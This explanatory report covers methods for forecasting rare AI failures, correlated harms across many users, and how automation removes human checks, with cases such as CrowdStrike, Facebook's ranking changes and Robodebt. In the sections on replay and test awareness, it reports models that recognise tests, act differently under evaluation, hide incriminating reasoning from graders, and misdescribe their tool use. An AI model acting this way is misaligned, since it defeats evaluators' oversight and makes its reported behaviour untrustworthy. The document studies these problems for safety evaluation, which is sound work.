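Two other errors depend on the model. If the highest scores curve away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If real use includes a rare and risky kind of query that the test set lacks, the forecast will tend to be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt that occurs once in 100 million and makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably not include one, but ten billion real prompts would include about 100.

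Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts on real prompts were too low for all eleven models they tested. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The test covered only one dataset and one behaviour, but it suggests that the cautious bias in the earlier experiments may not carry over to ordinary use.

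If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to fail more predictably. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. Without a safeguard, this training can make the model easier to forecast by making it more dangerous. In one run, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a bad outcome rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore discards any training signal that would raise an input's risk score.

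They tested it on a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Especially strong attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for ordinary safety training. In a second game, where a simulated agent had to avoid traps, the new training did no better than ordinary training until they also applied a statistical correction to the forecasts. Both kinds of training made the password about equally safe, so the new method's main benefit was a more reliable forecast. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the method works on leading models.

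### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Measuring the probability that a request elicits a harmful answer takes a lot of compute, because the request has to be repeated many times. Angell and colleagues tested several small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it produced only its most likely response. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

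Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid so many repetitions. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 in the original model and one in ten in the unsafe version. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives that answer about 50 times. Each occurrence counts as a thousandth, so the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability of one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

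The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rephrasing. Testing only one version of each request can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk from users who phrase it differently.

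Pernice and Aranguri report a larger reduction in sampling in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They blend a model with a version altered to remove its refusals, measure how often different blends comply with harmful requests, and extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than simply repeating each request. However, the test measured how well the method separated requests the model sometimes obeyed from those it never obeyed in 100,000 attempts. The method can do that well and still misjudge the exact rates, which the harm formula requires.

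These methods sample many answers to given requests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead searches for the inputs that cause errors, using school mathematics problems whose details can be varied. It samples error-prone problems more often, then corrects for this when estimating the failure rate. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4, which would be easy to miss in an ordinary test.

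An estimate of rare failures made from few tests helps predict harm only if the test inputs represent what real users send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare, extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations and without access to a model's internals. The method reaches extreme cases in stages. If one prompt in ten passes a first threshold, and one in ten of those passes a higher one, the probability of passing both is one in 100. But the prompts come from a mathematical procedure for generating text, and Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that their results don't estimate how often failures occur in deployment.

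### Replaying real conversations before release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses real conversations to make its tests more representative. The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next answer. An automated grader then looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers check their forecasts by applying the same grader to real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

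OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases when the true number was 10. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of 13. OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was right for seven of 13.

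Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model took much less work than the simulation and did about as well overall. It gave a better forecast in nine of the 20 categories, and the simulation's average score was no better. But the simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. Developers can't know in advance whether it will.

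The GPT-5.4 results are also slightly weaker evidence than they would be if the forecasts had been fixed before launch. According to an appendix to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the team revised its forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes, and corrected errors in the comparison data afterwards.

The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Over 100 million answers, the forecast rate would produce 1,700 failures and the real rate 35,200. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the live product. Without those differences, the forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most, so better engineering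 could remove much of the error.

However, better engineering won't reveal very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If each use of the health chatbot is one message, a failure that rare would still happen 500 times a week in the large release. Williams and colleagues suggest combining replay with importance sampling to reach rarer failures, but have not yet tested this.

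Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so it may become less useful as people find new uses for chatbots.

Systems that act on their own are harder to replay, because an unreleased coding agent with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and gave that model the original code and records of past tool use. When a model was then asked to tell a real session from a simulated one, it was wrong 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing.

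OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. By the rule of three, a type of failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000 similar tasks. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

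### What defeats these methods

All these estimates fail when real users differ from the test set. If the health chatbot's tests had left out questions about medicine doses, more tests of the same kind would never have revealed the 10,000 wrong answers a week in the large release. The replay study has such gaps because it excludes business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Attackers make estimation especially hard because they change their approach when one fails, and Jones and colleagues did not test that.

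A test set can also become outdated after launch. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often changed more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. New tools and abilities also lead people to try things that appear in no earlier conversation. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. A small live trial can reveal some of these before a wider release.

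Harms that build up over many conversations are even harder to forecast. Angell and colleagues judge one answer at a time, as OpenAI does in its replay. A chatbot that gradually encourages a user's delusions, or makes someone dependent on it, may never give an answer that looks dangerous by itself. A developer can apply the rule of three to people instead of answers, but each test then takes months. If 3,000 people used the health chatbot for six months and none came to harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be one person in 1,000. That would still allow harm to up to 10,000 of the large release's 10 million users over six months.

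Finally, a model may behave better when it suspects a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. This ability makes clean test results harder to trust, although recognising a test when asked does not prove that a model changes its behaviour. The news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than its predecessor to mention being tested, and that the evaluator Apollo Research thought this had undermined its tests.

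In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of 3,000 tests, only the other 30 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten. Replayed conversations should reduce this problem because they look like real use. But to detect deception and similar misbehaviour, OpenAI's graders also read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there. A replay could therefore prompt the same misbehaviour as real use, but the measured failure rate could still be too low because graders missed some of it.

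## Finding failures that strike many users at once

Forecasting methods estimate how often a system will fail, but a deployer also needs to know whether the failures will happen one at a time or all at once, because two systems with the same expected harm can cause very different amounts of harm in their worst years.

### Equal averages, different worst years

Suppose two systems each have one million users and cause an average of 100 harms a year. System A makes only isolated mistakes, so each user independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being harmed each year. System B causes harm only if it develops a defect, which has a 1% chance of happening each year and would harm 10,000 people. The standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly total varies around the average, is about 10 for System A (√(1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999)) and about 995 for System B (10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99)).

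Most real systems probably resemble System C. Isolated mistakes cause 90 of its 100 expected harms, and the other 10 come from a 0.1% yearly chance of the same large defect.

| | System A: isolated mistakes | System B: shared defect | System C: mostly isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harms per year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 995 | 316 |
| Harms in a typical year | about 100 | 0 | about 90 |
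| Average harms in the worst 1% of years | about 128 | 10,000 | about 1,100 |

System B has a 90% chance of harming no one in ten years, so its record would usually look far better than System A's. A deployer therefore has to search for shared causes of failure directly instead of waiting for them to show up in the data.

The general formula uses q, each user's chance of harm in the period, and ρ, the correlation between harm to one user and harm to another:

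variance = N × q × (1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If users' harms are independent, ρ is zero and the last bracket disappears. In System B, ρ is about 0.0099, which would be almost impossible to notice by comparing users. Such a small ρ still matters because a million users form about 500 billion pairs. Even a ρ of 0.0001 would raise System A's standard deviation from 10 to 100.

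As the number of users grows, the number of harms varies less relative to its average if failures are independent, but not if many users share the same failure. With 100 million users and the same q, the expected number of harms is 10,000. If the harms are independent, the standard deviation is 100, or 1% of the average. With System B's correlation, it is about 99,500, still about ten times the average.

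A deployer can list the possible shared causes and estimate how likely each one is to occur in a year and how many people it would harm before anyone repaired it. A rare cause increases the variance of yearly harm by roughly its probability times the square of the number of people it would harm. If two causes are equally likely but one harms ten times as many people, it adds ten times as much expected harm but a hundred times as much variance.

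### Why concentrated harm can cost more per person

The average loss per harm, s, can rise when many people need help at once. Suppose that local hospitals can promptly treat 500 extra patients a week, and that an injury costs $10,000 if treated promptly and $30,000 if treated late. System A injures about two people a week, who all get prompt treatment, so its expected cost is $1 million a year. If System B's defect injures 10,000 people in one week, 9,500 of them have to wait, and the total cost is $290 million. Given the 1% chance of this happening, System B's expected cost is $2.9 million a year, nearly three times System A's for the same expected number of injuries.

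Other kinds of help have limits too. Courts can hear only so many cases a month, so 10,000 claims would delay one another and other people's cases. A company that can easily refund 100 customers might go bankrupt before refunding 10,000. Support staff with a long queue may take weeks to reach the message that explains what went wrong.

The extra harm can also fall on people who never used the system. When a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in July 2024, hospitals had to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. The patients were not CrowdStrike's customers, so a count of users would leave them out. People may also find one accident with many victims less acceptable than many accidents with one victim each, even when the harm per person is the same.

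### One update and one supplier

Before any wide release, it is worth checking for four things that can cause failures for many users at once: an update that goes to everyone, a model behind many products, a common supplier, and feedback between users. The CrowdStrike outage involved both an update and a common supplier.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the company sent a routine update to its Windows security software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The update crashed millions of machines. The Hacker News (2024) reports that CrowdStrike blamed several shortcomings, most prominently a mismatch in the number of inputs one part of the software passed to another. AI companies also send updates to everyone at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively.

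CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they did not use the faulty file. A customer with a mix of operating systems would have kept some of its computers running. The number of people at risk from a defect therefore depends on how many copies of a system share the faulty part.

The outage hit airlines, hospitals and television stations, which have little in common except their supplier, so an airline's risk manager would have had no reason to study hospitals. To find shared suppliers, a deployer can list the outside models, data sources and software its product needs, then ask the suppliers of each what theirs needs.

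### One model behind many products

Organisations can make the same mistakes without installing the same update. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations use the same algorithm to make a type of decision. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm never breaks down and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

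In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's recruiter ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, while an algorithm does so 60% of the time. When either is wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to come second or last.

- If both firms use their own recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires the good applicant 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's recruiter takes a fresh look and picks the good applicant from the remaining two 62.5% of the time. The good applicant gets a job with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%.
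- If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses first succeeds 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm relies on the same mistaken ranking and picks the good applicant only 50% of the time. The total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

Each firm still does better with the algorithm whatever the other one does, so neither has a reason to switch back.

The loss in this example is only about one percentage point, and it may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

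A small average loss can still fall on the same people every time. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people independently, both will fail 1%. If both actually fail 5%, the ratio is five. In their experiments, systems with shared training data reliably had more homogeneous outcomes, but the results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed.

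### How alike language models' errors are

Buying from several AI companies gives less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

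Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that improving accuracy may not solve the problem of shared errors, though more accurate models also make fewer errors overall.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even closer match in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some questions may have leaked into the models' training data, but the correlation was 0.78 on the 414 that appeared not to have leaked. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15%, rather than the 67% expected from three independent forecasters. The models in both comparisons are now old, and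 newer ones may differ.

Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A deployer who relies on an automated checker should therefore measure how many of the deployed system's errors the checker catches.

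Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that screened real CVs for the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have received none.

Not all of these exclusions are errors, since some applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job and 20 careful human recruiters would have rejected many of the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and applicants with several offers have more choice.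 That argument depends on a roughly fixed number of jobs, so it doesn't apply to medical advice, where giving one patient the wrong dose doesn't get another patient a better one.

### Small effects on large populations

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show each user, usually by predicting what will get a response. They can cause widespread harm without a dramatic malfunction, because a slight change in ranking affects everyone who uses the platform. Users' reactions then change what other people see and what publishers produce.

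*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on such effects, run on the day of the US congressional elections, 2 November 2010. Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 people saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records and found that the message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the version without them had no measurable effect.

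Bond and colleagues estimated that seeing the message led about 60,000 people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because close friends had seen it. The 60,000 figure covers only people whose voting records could be matched, so it is lower than the 234,000 votes that multiplying 0.39 points by 60 million people would give. The standard error of 0.17 points implies a range of about 10,000 to 110,000 for that figure. For comparison, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the 2000 presidential election, by 537 votes.

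Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found that the message directly raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points. This was less than in the earlier experiment, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The message still produced more votes directly, about 90,000, because Facebook had more users by then. Its effect on users' friends added about 180,000 more. Higher turnout isn't harmful, but a misleading message that kept people at home could spread in the same way.

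Ordinary trials would miss such an effect. If half the participants would vote anyway, a trial needs roughly 260,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 percentage points.

The effects in Facebook's emotion experiment were smaller still. For a week in January 2012, the company hid some of the emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per 1,000 words they wrote. Hiding negative posts had effects of similar size in the opposite direction. Relative to the normal variation between people, the four effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations.

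Kramer and colleagues calculated that even an effect of 0.001 would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. This figure doesn't measure harm to people, because someone who writes fewer cheerful words may be matching the tone of the feed without feeling worse. The average effect could also reflect a tiny change in everyone or a large change in a few vulnerable people, and only the large change would be likely to cause serious harm. The journal's editor, Verma, later published an expression of concern that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

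There is other evidence that emotional expression spreads between users. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. Rain is useful for testing this because friends in another city cannot have caused it.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

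In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that produced what it called "meaningful social interactions". It gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents. Before other adjustments, a post that started an argument with ten long comments would earn 300 points, three times as many as a post with 100 likes.

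Facebook said publicly that it aimed to improve users' well-being, but the documents show it was also concerned about falling engagement. The new measure helped with that problem, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

Publishers and politicians soon adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but "you use what works". The head of BuzzFeed complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Facebook's data scientists concluded in internal memos that giving heavy weight to reshared posts made angry voices more prominent.

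These accounts suggest a plausible mechanism but do not measure its size. The Polish figure is a party's own estimate, and BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began after the Catalan independence clashes of 2017, which could explain much of the rise. A Facebook spokesman told them that divisions in society had been growing for decades before such platforms existed.

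Shen (2025) provides stronger evidence that ranking affects what publishers write. Shen compared US newspapers' print headlines with their online ones, which were more politically slanted and emotional. When Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved closer to that of the print ones. Publishers' reactions to ranking can therefore lessen harm as well as add to it.

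### Experiments that found little change in attitudes

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company, tested whether changing consenting users' feeds would change their political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) followed 23,377 people for three months and reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36%. They detected no change in any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party).

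*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) tested the effect of giving people chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Participants spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that another trial, which removed reshared posts, also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

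These results are good evidence against large, quick effects on individual users, but they don't rule out small ones. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Suppose that attitudes follow a bell curve and that only people at least two standard deviations above the average are likely to harass political opponents. A shift of just under 0.12 would raise the share of users above that threshold from 2.3% to 3.0%. Facebook had 231 million monthly US users at the time, so about 1.7 million more people would cross it. A shift of 0.03 would add nearly 400,000.

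More recent experiments have found effects of about that size. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) found that showing people fewer hostile political posts on X reduced polarisation by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested for six months five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. That is about how much polarisation rises in the United States in two and a half years, based on the long-term trend. The rankings did not measurably change support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

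Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the 2020 results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Neither change affected polarisation or party loyalty.

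Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after the algorithm is gone. The 2020 trials removed algorithms from people who had already used them for years, so the trials could have missed this lasting influence. The result also means that deployers may not be able to undo a system's effects by withdrawing it.

### What trials on individuals cannot detect

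A trial that assigns individual users to different versions compares those versions while the rest of the platform stays the same. It cannot measure effects that reach both groups equally or appear only after everyone has switched to the new version.

Suppose a new ranking directly raises each user's exposure to hostile posts by one unit, and publishers would respond to a full launch by writing harsher posts, which would add three more units. In a trial with 1% of users, publishers have little reason to change what they write. If a few do, people in both the trial and control groups see their posts, so the difference between the groups hardly changes. The trial therefore measures an increase of one unit, although a full launch would cause an increase of four.

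Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect that a full launch of their rankings would reduce polarisation further, because less polarised users share less polarising content and creators would have new incentives. With an engagement-driven ranking, the same process could increase polarisation. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on this kind of feedback, in which rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings together increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content.

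A related error occurs when treated users influence friends in the control group, because both groups then change and the measured difference is too small. Bond and colleagues dealt with this by separately comparing the friends of people who had and had not seen the voting message. A trial that ignored friends would have missed most of the estimated additional votes.

Trials that give a whole city, country or group of friends the same version can capture more of these effects, because most of a person's contacts then use that version too. They are less precise, since 20 cities provide only 20 largely independent comparisons, however many people live in them. Publishers that serve the whole world may not respond to a change in one city, so a deployer should also track what they produce after a wider launch.

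### Faster discovery and central repair

Scale also makes some shared defects easier to find and fix. In the health chatbot example, a thousandfold increase in users raised the harm from one defect only about twentyfold, because the larger number of users exposed it sooner. Ten reports of the same wrong dose point to a common cause, and the company can then correct one model for everyone. If a thousand clinics each had a different flaw in their dosing advice, someone would have to find and correct each flaw separately.

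These advantages are greatest when a failure is obvious and the faulty system can still receive a correction. The CrowdStrike crashes were obvious at once, but a computer can't download a fix if it can't start. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days after the update.

Facebook's ranking change had the opposite difficulty. The company could have altered every feed centrally, but the harm was gradual and hard to attribute. Surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse, but Facebook did not reduce the weight on expected reshares for civic and health posts until spring 2020. Repair also depended on whether the company was willing to make it, however many users were affected. Hagey and Horwitz report that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive,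 did not want to extend the change if it reduced engagement.

Whether one shared system is safer than several separate ones depends partly on how much better the shared one is. Suppose ten separate systems replace System B, each with 100,000 users and a 1% yearly chance of its own defect that harms 1,000 people. Expected harm stays at 100 people a year, but the standard deviation falls from 995 to about 315. The chance of at least one defect in a given year rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

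Suppose instead that the ten companies pool their testing budgets and reduce System B's chance of a defect from 1% to 0.2%. Expected harm falls to 20 people a year, but the standard deviation is about 447 and the worst case is still 10,000 people. A deployer who cares mainly about the average should prefer the well-tested shared system, while one who could not cope with 10,000 injuries at once might choose the ten separate systems. That choice works only if the ten fail independently, and the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured suggest that products from different companies may not.

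## Judging how far automation removes human checks

Whether a failure threatens one user or thousands, automation often removes the people who could have caught it in time.

Srivastava and Sah include this effect in their formula for the expected loss from one decision:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and automation level) × expected severity

These are the p, h and s of the five-factor formula, except that h now depends on A, an automation level between 0 and 1. Srivastava and Sah invent a lender that uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The system mishandles 3% of them, and each uncaught mistake costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of the mistakes get through and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If staff review every approval above $10,000, only 15% get through and the loss is $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender saves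 a net $950,000 a month without improving the model.

Spending on reviewers rises with the number of applications, while software can handle another thousand cases for very little money. A growing organisation is therefore always tempted to drop the human check, even when the check is worth its cost on every case.

### Three dimensions of automation

Srivastava and Sah give each of their three dimensions a score:

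- Decision authority is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves what the system proposes, and 1 if the system decides.
- Override runs from 0 to 1, and is higher the harder it is for a person to overrule the system.
- Detection also runs from 0 to 1, and is higher the longer a failure goes unnoticed.

The automation level A is the highest of the three scores. Suppose the health chatbot starts to order repeat prescriptions. A pharmacist approves each order (0.5) and can easily cancel it (0.2), but nobody compares the orders with patients' records until a yearly audit (0.9). Srivastava and Sah would set A at 0.9 rather than at the average of 0.53, because one weak point can be enough to allow harm. An order that the pharmacist wrongly approves could go out every month for a year.

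The highest score is a useful warning about where to look first, but a poor estimate of h. If a system decides alone, A is 1 whether somebody notices its failures within a minute or a year, so even heavy spending on monitoring would not change the score.

Measuring h directly is better. Srivastava and Sah prove that h equals the share of failures that the system carries out, if every failure it carries out does harm. The pharmacy could slip 100 wrong orders into the queue, count how many the pharmacist approves, and withdraw those before they reach a patient. If the pharmacist approves 30, h is at most about 30% for errors of that kind. It may be lower, since some patients will notice the wrong pills.

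### What Knight Capital can and cannot show

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012 the firm installed new trading software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The firm lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff halted the software.

They put A at about 0.9, use the same value for the probability of harm, and estimate that the firm could have lost at most $500 million. They then solve $440 million = P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that each software deployment had a 98% chance of failure.

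That conclusion doesn't follow. The left side of the formula is an average over all deployments, including the ones that went well, but $440 million is the loss from one deployment that failed. A firm with a 98% chance of disaster at each update would be unlikely to survive its first few. Estimating the failure rate requires knowing the number of updates. If Knight had installed 500 and one had failed, the estimated rate would be 0.2%, and the expected loss would be $0.9 million per update.

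The scores don't fit the rule for choosing A either. Srivastava and Sah describe Knight's order execution as fully autonomous, which should make A equal to 1. They imagine a safer Knight with automatic halts and human approval of unusual orders, and give it an A of 0.3, although human approval alone scores 0.5. They assume these safeguards would cut the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.15. The resulting 83% reduction in expected loss would be the same at any failure rate, but it depends entirely on the assumed 0.15.

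A simpler calculation, which needs neither number, starts from Knight's average loss of $9.8 million a minute. If the losses came evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million. The halt would have lowered s but not h, because it would have reduced the harm without preventing it. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, automation changes only h, although they accept that severity may also vary with automation, especially when an AI agent makes several mistakes before anyone notices.

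They also assume that automation leaves the failure rate unchanged, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. For example, Knight's high level of automation may have discouraged careful testing. A welfare scheme in Australia is a much better test of the assumption.

### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme, begun in 2015, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used fixed rules with no machine learning, and the Royal Commission that investigated it called the automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system divided a person's yearly pay, taken from tax records, evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher,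 the person had to either repay part of the benefit or prove that they had not under-reported their income.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. The yearly pay is A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight on average. The system would count A$500 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. In an article in The Conversation, the commission's expert on averaging identified students as one group for whom the method fails, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

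The government had compared tax and welfare records for years, but the earlier process included several human checks. The table draws on the Royal Commission's overview, as reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

| | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the tax data | A reason to open a review | Enough to raise a debt |
| Who gathered the evidence | A compliance officer, who could require details from employers | The recipient, for periods up to five years back |
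| Use of averaging | Limited, and often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic, unless the department accepted other information |
| Contact with staff | An officer handled each file | Mostly online, with letters that left out the compliance division's phone number |
| Volume | About 20,000 reviews a year | 20,000 notices a week from September 2016 |

Recipients thus replaced trained officers as the main check on the system, but many could not catch its errors. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some letters went to old addresses. Other people confirmed their correct yearly earnings online without any warning that the system would average them. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have predicted that most would not correct an error. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against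 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

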